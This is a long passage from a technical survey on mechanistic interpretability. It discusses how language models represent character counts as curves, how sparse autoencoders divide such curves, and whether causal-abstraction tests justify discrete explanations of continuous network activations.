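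A simplified version shows why this needs more than one dimension. Suppose the model stored the count $i$ and the width $k$ as single numbers. An attention score is a product, so a count of 45 in a line of 50 would score 2,250, and a count of 50 in a line of 100 would score 5,000. The score would be higher in the line with far more room left. Now suppose the model stores each number as an angle of 2 degrees per character, and the head rotates the count by 10 degrees. The score becomes

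$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is broad, however. A second pair of dimensions that turns faster, at 12 degrees per character, makes it sharper:

| Characters remaining | Slow pair | Fast pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0.87 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
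| 35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

As a side effect, the score in the last row rises again at the wrong distance. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in the real model, where softmax makes them harmless. The real curve is also close to a sum of sines and cosines, which explains at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

The archival version of the paper (2026) reports that the directions for a count and a line width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the boundary head's query and key matrices rotated them, the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A head chosen at random from the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

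A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances, because its output can be similar at different ones. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The outputs of two other heads, which had different rotations, varied most between 10 and 20 characters and between 5 and 15, respectively. Added together, the three outputs formed a two-dimensional curve that separated all the distances.

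### The decision to break the line

Late in the model, activations represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Both quantities are graded, but the decision that depends on them is discrete. The model should break the line if the word is longer than the remaining space. Because the two quantities have separate directions, a flat boundary divides the combinations that fit from those that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations also worked on real text, with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it ranked a random place where a line break belonged above a random place where none did.

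To test whether the model uses these curves, Gurnee and colleagues edited its activations on a prompt whose lines were 50 characters wide. The current line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and period, so it did not fit. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Editing only the six dimensions of the count curve still changed whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining also controlled the prediction. Removing either set of dimensions greatly affected prediction error only where the next token was a line break.

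They also predicted a way to mislead the model. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of 180 other two-character strings disrupted the prediction much less. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly code symbols, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

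The interventions on the curves are good evidence that these dimensions matter, but the detailed results come from one prompt. The interventions also moved the activation only to averages for whole-number counts, so they don't show what the model does with a point between two counts.

### Two descriptions of one count

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Describing a boundary head with latents requires a separate weight for every pair of count and width latents, while describing it with the curve requires little more than one rotation. They call the added complexity of the latent description a *complexity tax*.

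The researchers nevertheless say that latents made the discovery possible. Their first attempt, without latents, failed because they searched for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the count and the line width. Curves are practical mainly for variables that a researcher can already name and measure. For the parts of the task that involved meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, the researchers relied on latents alone.

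T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Variation in count explained by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 36% (one model) |

In the Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, the average activations followed smooth curves, and three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variance. SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contained latents that were most active at particular positions, such as the 62nd or 69th character. Size alone didn't explain which models counted well, since Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2.

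The study replicates the curve and its latents but not the mechanism. T-Tech made no interventions, and because it used only one line width, it could not test whether heads compare the count with different widths.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In *capture*, a small group of latents covers the whole curve, and all of them are active at every point. For example, two latents with strengths $2 + \cos\theta$ and $2 + \sin\theta$ could represent a circle, with a constant offset to remove the 2s. The pair would give the exact angle, though neither latent would mean anything alone.

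In *tiling*, each latent responds to one part of the curve, as the ten count latents do. Bhalla and colleagues call this *shattering* when the sets of active latents barely overlap from one part of the curve to another. *Dilution* is a mixture of the shared group and the local detectors, in which many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

They prove that an SAE with low reconstruction error captures a curve if its dictionary contains a suitable small group of directions and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. The proof assumes an idealized way of computing the latents' strengths. For a circle, any two directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below one third. Seven latents that point to evenly spaced weekdays break this condition, because neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

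They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied variables such as temperature, age, color and year. For each variable, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve the group reproduced. Accuracy kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute curves. For the year variable, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. The label "years ending in 7" would fit one of the last-digit latents but would not show that it belongs to a larger structure.

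Dilution also makes the other latents on a curve hard to find. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had, they failed to separate the latents for days, colors and temperatures. Grouping by which latents occur together or exclude one another worked better. They also found a curve they had not looked for this way, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

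### A unique list of graded features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the opposing position, that activations are built from a definite list of features, which it calls atomic. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths. Under this assumption, the strengths can't be negative, at most $K$ of them are nonzero, and the directions must be distinct enough that the activation determines the strengths.

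Their first theorem gives a condition under which this list is unique. If every set of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A shorter list would need at least $2K$ active features for some input. Similarly, replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with one word for the pair saves space when both are present, but describing a tree without a sidewalk then takes two words, one for the pair and another to cancel the sidewalk.

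The theorem assumes that features vary in strength. For each set of $K$ active features, the combinations of strengths must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces. If every feature were either 0 or 1, each set would have just one combination, and the condition would fail whenever $K$ is at least 2. Evidence for the theory therefore supports a discrete inventory of features, but not the claim that each feature is only on or off.

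A second theorem predicts that an SAE too small to hold every feature on the list will recover the most common ones. Larger SAEs should keep those features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the first model and 69.4% for the second had a match in every larger SAE. Matching latents by how their strengths varied over texts gave 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

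These results count against the view that SAE features are mostly accidents of training. But a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of 45 degrees, and about 30% of the directions had no match in at least one larger SAE. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream, where the disputed curves have been found, a natural place to test the theory next.

They attribute many of the remaining differences to SAEs that are too small or allow too few active latents. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with two latents does best by learning one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can recover the separate features. In their experiments, some broad features disappeared in mid-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. The effect went away when the smaller SAEs were allowed more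 active latents.

This account could also explain a finding that seems to contradict the theory. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active for a noun with and without adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its latents should include those for "shovel", but adding adjectives removed some of the noun's latents. If those latents were mixtures of several atomic features, a larger SAE might keep them.

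Peng and colleagues also argue that a list of features can produce a curve. They took 12 latents related to months and measured how strongly each was active for all 366 dates of the year. These strengths, without the latents' directions, reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. The strengths of eight color latents did the same for 374 colors. Because they chose the latents and filtered the colors after inspecting the data, the results show that a list of features can account for these curves, not that this account is generally better. The account also depends on graded strengths, because the dates would collapse into 12 points if each month's latent were on during its month and off otherwise.

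### Observations that would separate the two views

The 70% persistence is weaker evidence in this dispute than it seems, because latents that tile a curve can persist too. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count curve into very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first range, which then fixes the others. Some latents, though, split in ways that depended on line width.

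The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to curves either. It requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, but latents for the 20th and 120th characters are never both active at the same position. The strengths of neighboring latents also don't vary independently, since one falls as the other rises.

A better test would use a curve without a natural starting point, such as the circle of hues. If the model has a fixed list of hue features, large enough SAEs should place their latents at the same hues, whatever their type or random seed. If the model has only a smooth circle, the latents could sit anywhere along it, and larger SAEs could divide it more finely. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents agreed poorly across types of SAE, while the curves the latents described together agreed well. This favors a smooth curve, although comparing types of SAE is a harder test for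 the latents than Peng and colleagues' comparison across sizes.

An intervention that activates two distant count latents at once, say those for 20 and 120 characters, could also help. If the latents are separate features, later layers should respond to both. If the curve is the real unit, the combined activation lies off the curve and need not correspond to any count. None of these studies reports this experiment.

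### Smooth steering and sharp jumps

Steering experiments seem to support the idea that models store continuous variables on curves. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from one value's average to the next in five to ten small steps. After a sentence about the temperature outside, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Moving from Wednesday to Thursday also produced a smooth change. But Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps when they mixed the activations of unrelated prompts.

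One reason for the difference is how far a straight path between two points strays from the curve. On a circle, a straight line between points 10 degrees apart strays by less than half a percent of the radius. Between neighboring weekdays it strays by about 10%, and between opposite points it passes through the center. Two unrelated prompts may have no curve of real activations connecting them.

Moving activations off the curve can change the output in unintended ways. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model whose predictions followed a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. When they pushed its activations in a straight line until the mean reached 500, the predictions became much more spread out. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean reached 500 and the distribution kept its shape.

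The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at constant speed. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. At layer 28, it changed more smoothly. Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that boundaries sharpen over successive layers would explain this, since few layers remain after layer 28. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19, so their smooth result does not rule out a stepped response to steering at earlier layers.

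Smooth steering late in the network is also weak evidence that intermediate values mean anything. If little more than a linear readout follows the steered layer, an activation halfway between Wednesday and Thursday will give both words similar probabilities, even if the model has only seven separate weekday states.

Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, so late on Wednesday might lie close to Thursday. In sentences that gave an hour and a day, the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour, but an equally strong push in a direction outside the circle changed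 the prediction by one to two hours. Neither uncertainty about the day nor weekday mentions in ordinary web text filled the gaps.

Part of the step pattern may come from the names of the days, which are discrete tokens. When Gupta and colleagues excluded weekday names from the measured output, the steps became smaller but did not disappear.

Weekday activations form seven clusters along their curve because the gaps between days are several times larger than the shifts that context produces. Character counts are also always whole numbers, but the activations for neighboring counts overlap. After the first layers, probes for the count had a typical error of five characters. Rounding the activation to one of a few values would lose information that the model needs to decide whether a word fits.

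## When a discrete explanation is true of a continuous network

The counting network matched the parity machine on every string, which shows that correct answers do not establish a mechanism. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard that requires a network and a simpler model to agree even when a researcher changes something inside both. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this relation as a possible gold standard for interpretability.

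### Interventions that must agree

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network and its explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing them. An alignment assigns each variable $V$ of the explanation its own group of network activations, $h$, and a function $\pi$ that maps the state of $h$ to a value of $V$. The explanation leaves out all other activations.

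For one variable and the final answer, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\text{answer}\big(N_{h \leftarrow c}(x)\big) = E_{V \leftarrow \pi(c)}(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every activation $c$ that $\pi$ can translate. On the left, the network $N$ runs on $x$ with $h$ set to $c$. On the right, the explanation $E$ runs on $x$ with $V$ set to the corresponding value. The full definition requires the same agreement for the other variables and for changes to several variables at once.

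The map $\pi$ makes the explanation discrete. If $\pi$ gives two activations $c$ and $c'$ the same value, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the network must give the same answer for both, whatever the input. Saying that an activation means "true" therefore implies that every other activation with that meaning could replace it. As with replaceability, the activations don't have to cluster.

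Geiger and colleagues call this step, in which many values become one, a *value merge*. They borrow the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A coarse variable is the better explanation if finer differences have no effect, but it is wrong if they do.

One of their own examples fails this test. A small ReLU network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

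$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 + x_2 + |x_1 - x_2|\big)$$

Two hidden neurons store the difference between the two inputs, one for each sign. Geiger and colleagues merge their values into a single bit that records which input is larger, and the simplified model outputs that input. This gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. But if we run the network on (3, 1) and replace the two neurons' activations with those from (10, 1), the network outputs ½(3 + 1 + 9) = 6.5. The simplified model still outputs 3, because the bit is the same for both pairs. The network uses the size of the difference, which the bit leaves out, so the simplified model is not a causal abstraction of the network.

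### An AND of two comparisons

Consider an invented network that says whether a price $p$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, all in dollars. It has two neurons,

$$a = \sigma\big(4(p - l)\big), \qquad b = \sigma\big(4(u - p)\big)$$

and it answers yes if $a + b$ is greater than 1.5. The proposed explanation has two Boolean variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. If prices are in whole cents and the bounds are at least $2.50 apart, the network and the explanation agree on every input.

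The table shows two interchange interventions, which copy $a$ from the run on a source input into the run on a base input.

| Base | Source | $a$ from source | $b$ from base | Network's answer | Explanation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50, bounds $2.50 and $7.50 | $9.50, bounds $3.50 and $8.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| $7.40, bounds $2.50 and $7.50 | $3.60, bounds $3.50 and $8.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no | yes |

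The base price of $1.50 is too low, so the network normally outputs no. The source price of $9.50 is above its own lower bound, and copying $a$ from that run changes the output to yes, as the explanation predicts.

The swap between $7.40 and $3.60 fails because each price is only ten cents inside the relevant bound. Both Boolean variables are true, but $a + b$ is only 1.20. The network still works when one variable is weakly true, but not when both are. This never matters on ordinary inputs, because the bounds are at least $2.50 apart and no price can be ten cents from both.

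This network would pass the two-value rounding test that Gao and colleagues applied to sparse circuits, because rounding $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, leaves every answer unchanged. This shows that one well-chosen value can replace all the activations that mean "true", but causal abstraction requires that any of them can replace any other. The network would meet both standards if its neurons were steeper. With 400 in place of 4, a price one cent inside a bound gives an activation of 0.98, so two such activations still add up to more than 1.5.

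### How average scores hide failures near a threshold

Few explanations of trained networks are exact, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same answer. Suppose that in the invented network, the source price's distance from its lower bound and the base price's distance from its upper bound are each spread evenly from five dollars inside the bound to five dollars outside it. About one swap in 450 then fails, so the accuracy is 99.8%. But every swap fails when both prices are inside their bounds by 25 cents or less.

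Interchange accuracy is one case of what Geiger and colleagues call approximate abstraction, in which a researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, how often to sample each intervention and how to combine the results. Geiger and colleagues mention using the largest disagreement instead of the average, and by that standard the Boolean explanation of the invented network fails completely. A researcher could also report accuracy separately for inputs near the threshold.

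Scoring only the most likely answer also hides graded effects. If a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.55, the answer is still "yes" and the swap counts as a success, even though the network responded to a difference that the explanation leaves out.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests interchangeability by replacing activations throughout the network. According to Geiger and colleagues, it works backwards from the output. If a component represents a variable under the explanation, the method recomputes that component from another random input for which the variable has the same value. For connections that don't matter under the explanation, it can use any random input. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform about as well as before.

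Because causal scrubbing also randomizes everything the explanation leaves out, it can expose a graded signal that bypasses the proposed variables. But unlike interchange interventions, it never changes a variable from true to false to test the explanation's prediction. Its result is also an average, so it can miss rare failures near a threshold.

Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test for coarse variables. If a variable records only whether a price is above a bound, the test can swap in activations from a large share of all inputs. For a variable that records the exact price in cents, it can swap activations only between inputs with the same price. A good score is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation that uses the Boolean variable than for one that uses the exact price.

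### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used interchange interventions on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it to say yes only if a price was between two bounds. Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99, and the bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

A variable may not line up with particular neurons, so the researchers first rotated the 4,096-number vector at a chosen layer and token, then swapped some of the rotated coordinates between runs. They used gradient descent to choose the rotation and the number of coordinates that made Alpaca's answers match the explanation's as often as possible. In successful cases, each variable needed 5–10% of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, because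 of the rotation, the explanation is an abstraction of the transformed network.

The researchers compared four explanations. The scores are for the best combination of layer and token, on examples not used to fit the rotation.

| Explanation | What the swap transfers | Best accuracy | Typical accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
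| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The number halfway between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds, as a pair of numbers | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The Boolean explanations also held up under new conditions. A rotation fitted with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 when tested with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the score of the two-variable explanation only to 0.83.

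This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each bound and uses the results, but it doesn't show that the model stores them as Booleans. Suppose the model instead stores the margin, $p - l$, as a real number. The right answer depends only on whether the margin is positive, so an explanation with this graded variable predicts the same answer as the Boolean one after every swap, and both would score 0.90.

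The number-valued explanations that did worse concern the bounds, not the margin. Wu and colleagues swapped activations only at the price token and later ones. Alpaca could store the bounds at earlier tokens and retrieve them through attention, so the low scores are weak evidence against graded variables in general.

Wu and colleagues also don't report accuracy by distance from the bound. A random source price is within 50 cents of its lower bound about 10% of the time, so even if all those swaps failed, the score would fall by only about ten points. A score of 0.90 is consistent with such failures, although Alpaca's ordinary mistakes probably explain some of the shortfall. A more informative experiment would vary the source's margin from a few cents to several dollars and record the probability of "yes" after each swap. If the variable is Boolean, the probability should depend only on whether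 the margin is positive.

### Many explanations for one network

Several different explanations of the same network can all score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations made of logic gates. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as gates. They also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR, and both fit the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

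A single neuron can compute different Boolean functions depending on the threshold applied to its activation. Suppose its activation is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. With a threshold of 0.2 the neuron computes OR, with 0.8 it computes AND, and with 0.5 it copies the first input. Kolen raised a similar objection about how observers divide up the states of recurrent networks.

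Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect leveled off after four gates.

Some of these explanations may not compete. If a network computes the same gate in two places, an explanation that names either place is correct, but Méloux and colleagues count the two explanations as incompatible. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from added noise), so few swaps could rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that several explanations are acceptable if each helps to predict and control the network. That standard may be enough for inputs like those already tested, but explanations with different thresholds can make different predictions about new ones.

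The experiment considered only Boolean explanations, so it doesn't compare discrete explanations with continuous ones.

### Alignments that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that causal abstraction becomes uninformative if researchers can transform activations in any way before swapping them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some invertible transformation makes the algorithm fit the network. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some activation.

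This is plausible because a transformation could store enough information in each of two coordinates to identify the input. Replacing one of the base input's coordinates with the source input's then creates a pair that identifies two different inputs, which no ordinary input produces. The transformation can therefore turn this pair into whichever activation produces the answer that the algorithm predicts.

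Such transformations can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model reads about two people and completes a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one Boolean variable, which represents the order in which the names appear. With flexible nonlinear transformations, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear transformations, it came close to a perfect match in a model with 410 million parameters only after the model was fully trained.

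One reply is to allow only linear transformations, such as the rotation that Wu and colleagues used. This makes the scores informative, but it assumes that the network represents variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Curved representations need not require a nonlinear transformation, since swapping the few dimensions that contain the character-count curve transfers the whole representation of the count.

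Another reply is to test the alignment on other inputs, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the transformation will work for them. When Wu and colleagues fitted rotations to a model with random weights, the accuracy reached 0.69 at best, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero when they changed the prompts. However, Sutter and colleagues measured their scores on held-out examples, so new examples of the same kind do not always expose a false match.

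A flexible transformation can also make graded activations look discrete. A steep but invertible function can squeeze evenly spread activations into two tight groups, and its inverse can restore the original values. Clusters that appear only after such a transformation are therefore poor evidence that the network itself uses discrete states.

### Simplified models on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that explanations can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any unusual transformation. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each model's second attention layer used nesting depth to find the bracket that needed closing. The researchers simplified this layer by replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few cluster centers, keeping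 only a few dimensions of the queries and keys, or making attention pick only the highest-scoring position.

With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Clustering caused similar problems. For example, clusters fitted to depths of 1 to 10 include none for a depth of 12, so a bracket at that depth is grouped with those at one of the familiar depths.

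The simplified version, which picked a single position, matched the original on all the tests except those with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A discrete description can therefore make a network seem more reliable than it is. Similar gaps appeared in models that complete computer code, especially on tasks such as bracket matching that depend on using one feature precisely.

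A simplified network can fail even on familiar inputs if it keeps only the directions in which activations vary most. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two such directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the simplified network kept at least four directions.

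### Causal abstraction with real-valued variables

Causal abstraction also works with graded variables. An explanation of the network that finds the larger of two numbers can use the real number $D = |x_1 - x_2|$ in place of the faulty bit and output $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + D)$. Inserting the difference from (10, 1) into the run on (3, 1) now gives 6.5 in both the network and the explanation.

Activations with the same value must still be interchangeable, but far fewer activations share a value of $D$ than shared a value of the bit. The activations from (10, 1) can replace those from (12, 3), because both differences are 9, but not those from (3, 1), where the difference is 2. An explanation with finer variables satisfies the definition more easily but is less informative. At the extreme, an exact copy of the network satisfies the definition and explains nothing. This is a reason to start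 with a coarse variable and refine it only if swapping activations with the same value changes the output.

Work on abstraction uses both continuous and discrete high-level variables. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) studies linear abstractions, in which a high-level variable can be a weighted sum of lower-level ones and so take any real value. It also describes a method by Xia and Bareinboim that clusters lower-level values to obtain high-level ones.

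Tests of real-valued variables in trained networks still appear to be rare. Sutter and colleagues ran one on a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors match in both pairs or neither, rather than in only one. The proposed variable was a copy of the first vector, which consists of four real numbers. Interchange accuracy was only about 50%, even with a nonlinear transformation. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the vector but the transformation was not powerful enough to isolate it.

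The closest example in language models may be Gurnee and colleagues' edits to the character count. A fuller test would use many pairs of counts and line widths, predict the probability of a line break after each swap, and measure how large the errors are. Unlike a yes-or-no score, this could distinguish a model that uses the exact count from one that only checks whether the next word fits.

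## How often published explanations test their thresholds

Discrete explanations of neural networks are appealing partly because networks can be compared to ordinary software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared a trained network to a compiled program, which lacks the original variable names. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. A line such as `y = x + 5` explains nothing until one knows what x and y stand for. Reverse engineering a program therefore requires dividing its memory into variables and working out what each one means, and Olah argues that researchers have to divide up activations in the same way.

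This is a reason to expect a discrete set of variables, but not to expect each variable to be on or off. A program's variable can hold a temperature of 21.37 as well as a yes or a no, and one of Olah's own examples is a direction for words that runs from small to large. Treating a variable as on or off requires a threshold and evidence that values on the same side of it are interchangeable. Gao and colleagues tested this by rounding the nodes of their weight-sparse circuits. They argue that a researcher must either explain a feature's strength or claim that the strength doesn't matter.

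### A sample of eleven explanations

No one appears to have systematically counted how many interpretability papers turn activations into categories, or how many test the result. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) comes closest, with a table that sorts 19 studies by the score they use to judge labels for neurons and similar units. By the paper's definitions, about a dozen of them use a score that first turns activations into 0s and 1s. The table doesn't record whether those studies tested their thresholds.

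The eleven explanations below were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the field as a whole tests its thresholds. Two of them label single neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched neurons in image networks with visual concepts such as lamps. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) matched neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

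Five of the papers are about circuits. Wang and colleagues (2022) described how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied how the same model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, a method that searches for circuits automatically. Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents, and Ameisen and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt.

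The other four are from 2026. *CSP-Atlas* looks for neurons in a sparse transformer that respond to elements of Python code, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* labels neurons in image networks. *WASD*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, explains a language model's output by a short list of neuron values. *The Sign Code* argues that networks depend far more on the signs of their activations than on the sizes.

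| Explanation | Quantity treated as a category | How the researchers chose the threshold | Test of replaceability | Cost of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | A neuron's activation at each place in an image | Top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, with no reason given | None | Unknown |
| Mu and Andreas | A neuron's activation | Top 0.5% for images, as in Network Dissection; above 0 for sentences | None in the main text | Unknown |
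| Wang and colleagues | An attention head's effect on the answer | By the size of the effect | Removal only | Unknown |
| Hanna and colleagues | A component's effect on the answer | By the size of the effect | Removal only | Unknown |
| Conmy and colleagues | A connection's effect on the predictions | A cutoff that the user sets | Removal only | Unknown |
| Marks and colleagues | A latent's effect on the answer | A cutoff that the user sets | Removal only | Unknown |
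| Ameisen and colleagues | A latent's influence, and its meaning | A cutoff for influence; labels by inspection | Removing or changing groups of latents | Unknown |
| *CSP-Atlas* | The size of each value in an MLP's output | A fixed minimum size, reached in a set share of 50 prompts | None in the extraction of circuits | Unknown |
| *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* | A neuron's activation relative to its median | Best of five settings from 4 to 12 | None; only the threshold varied | Unknown, but the labels' scores barely changed |
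| Yu and colleagues | A neuron's activation | 6.5 times its highest recorded value, from a search | Partial: one fixed value for many prompts | Output changed in about 8% of cases |
| *The Sign Code* | Every activation's sign | Zero | Yes, with the correct signs restored at every layer | Little or none in one image network |

The entries for the five circuit studies describe only their main methods, so an appendix could contain a further test. Based on the entries, nine of the eleven explanations do not establish what would be lost by rounding.

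### Leaving out a component and rounding its value

Most circuit work tests whether a component matters, not whether its exact value does. Suppose an attention head writes 2 on some prompts and 6 on others, and a later neuron changes the answer only when it receives more than 5. Replacing the head's output with its average, 4, produces wrong answers on the prompts where the head writes 6, so the head belongs in the circuit. A circuit that contains the head matches the full model because it runs with the head's real values. The match would be just as good if the neuron responded to every change between 2 and 6, so it doesn't show whether two values are enough to describe what the neuron uses.

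ACDC's threshold likewise applies to a connection's effect rather than to the number it carries, so the connections it keeps still carry real numbers. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces what each connection carries with the value from an altered prompt and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the original model. If the increase is below the threshold, ACDC removes the connection. With a threshold of 0.01, it would keep a connection with an effect of 0.011 and discard one with an effect of 0.009, although the two effects are nearly equal.

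In the greater-than task, the circuit has to represent the starting year quite precisely, using more than two values, to allow 18 and rule out 16 after "1517", and to allow 42 and rule out 40 after "1541". A single component could still be just on or off, but then several components would have to represent the year together. A list of the components that matter doesn't show whether each one is on or off or takes many values.

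Attribution graphs also keep graded values, because each node has an activation and each connection has a numerical weight. Researchers add the categories afterwards by grouping related nodes into "supernodes" and naming them, which can take one to two hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers base the names mainly on the texts that activate a latent most strongly and on the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, a name chosen this way may not fit the weaker activations. It can also leave out information, such as the exact character count that the strengths of neighboring latents carried in the study of line breaking.

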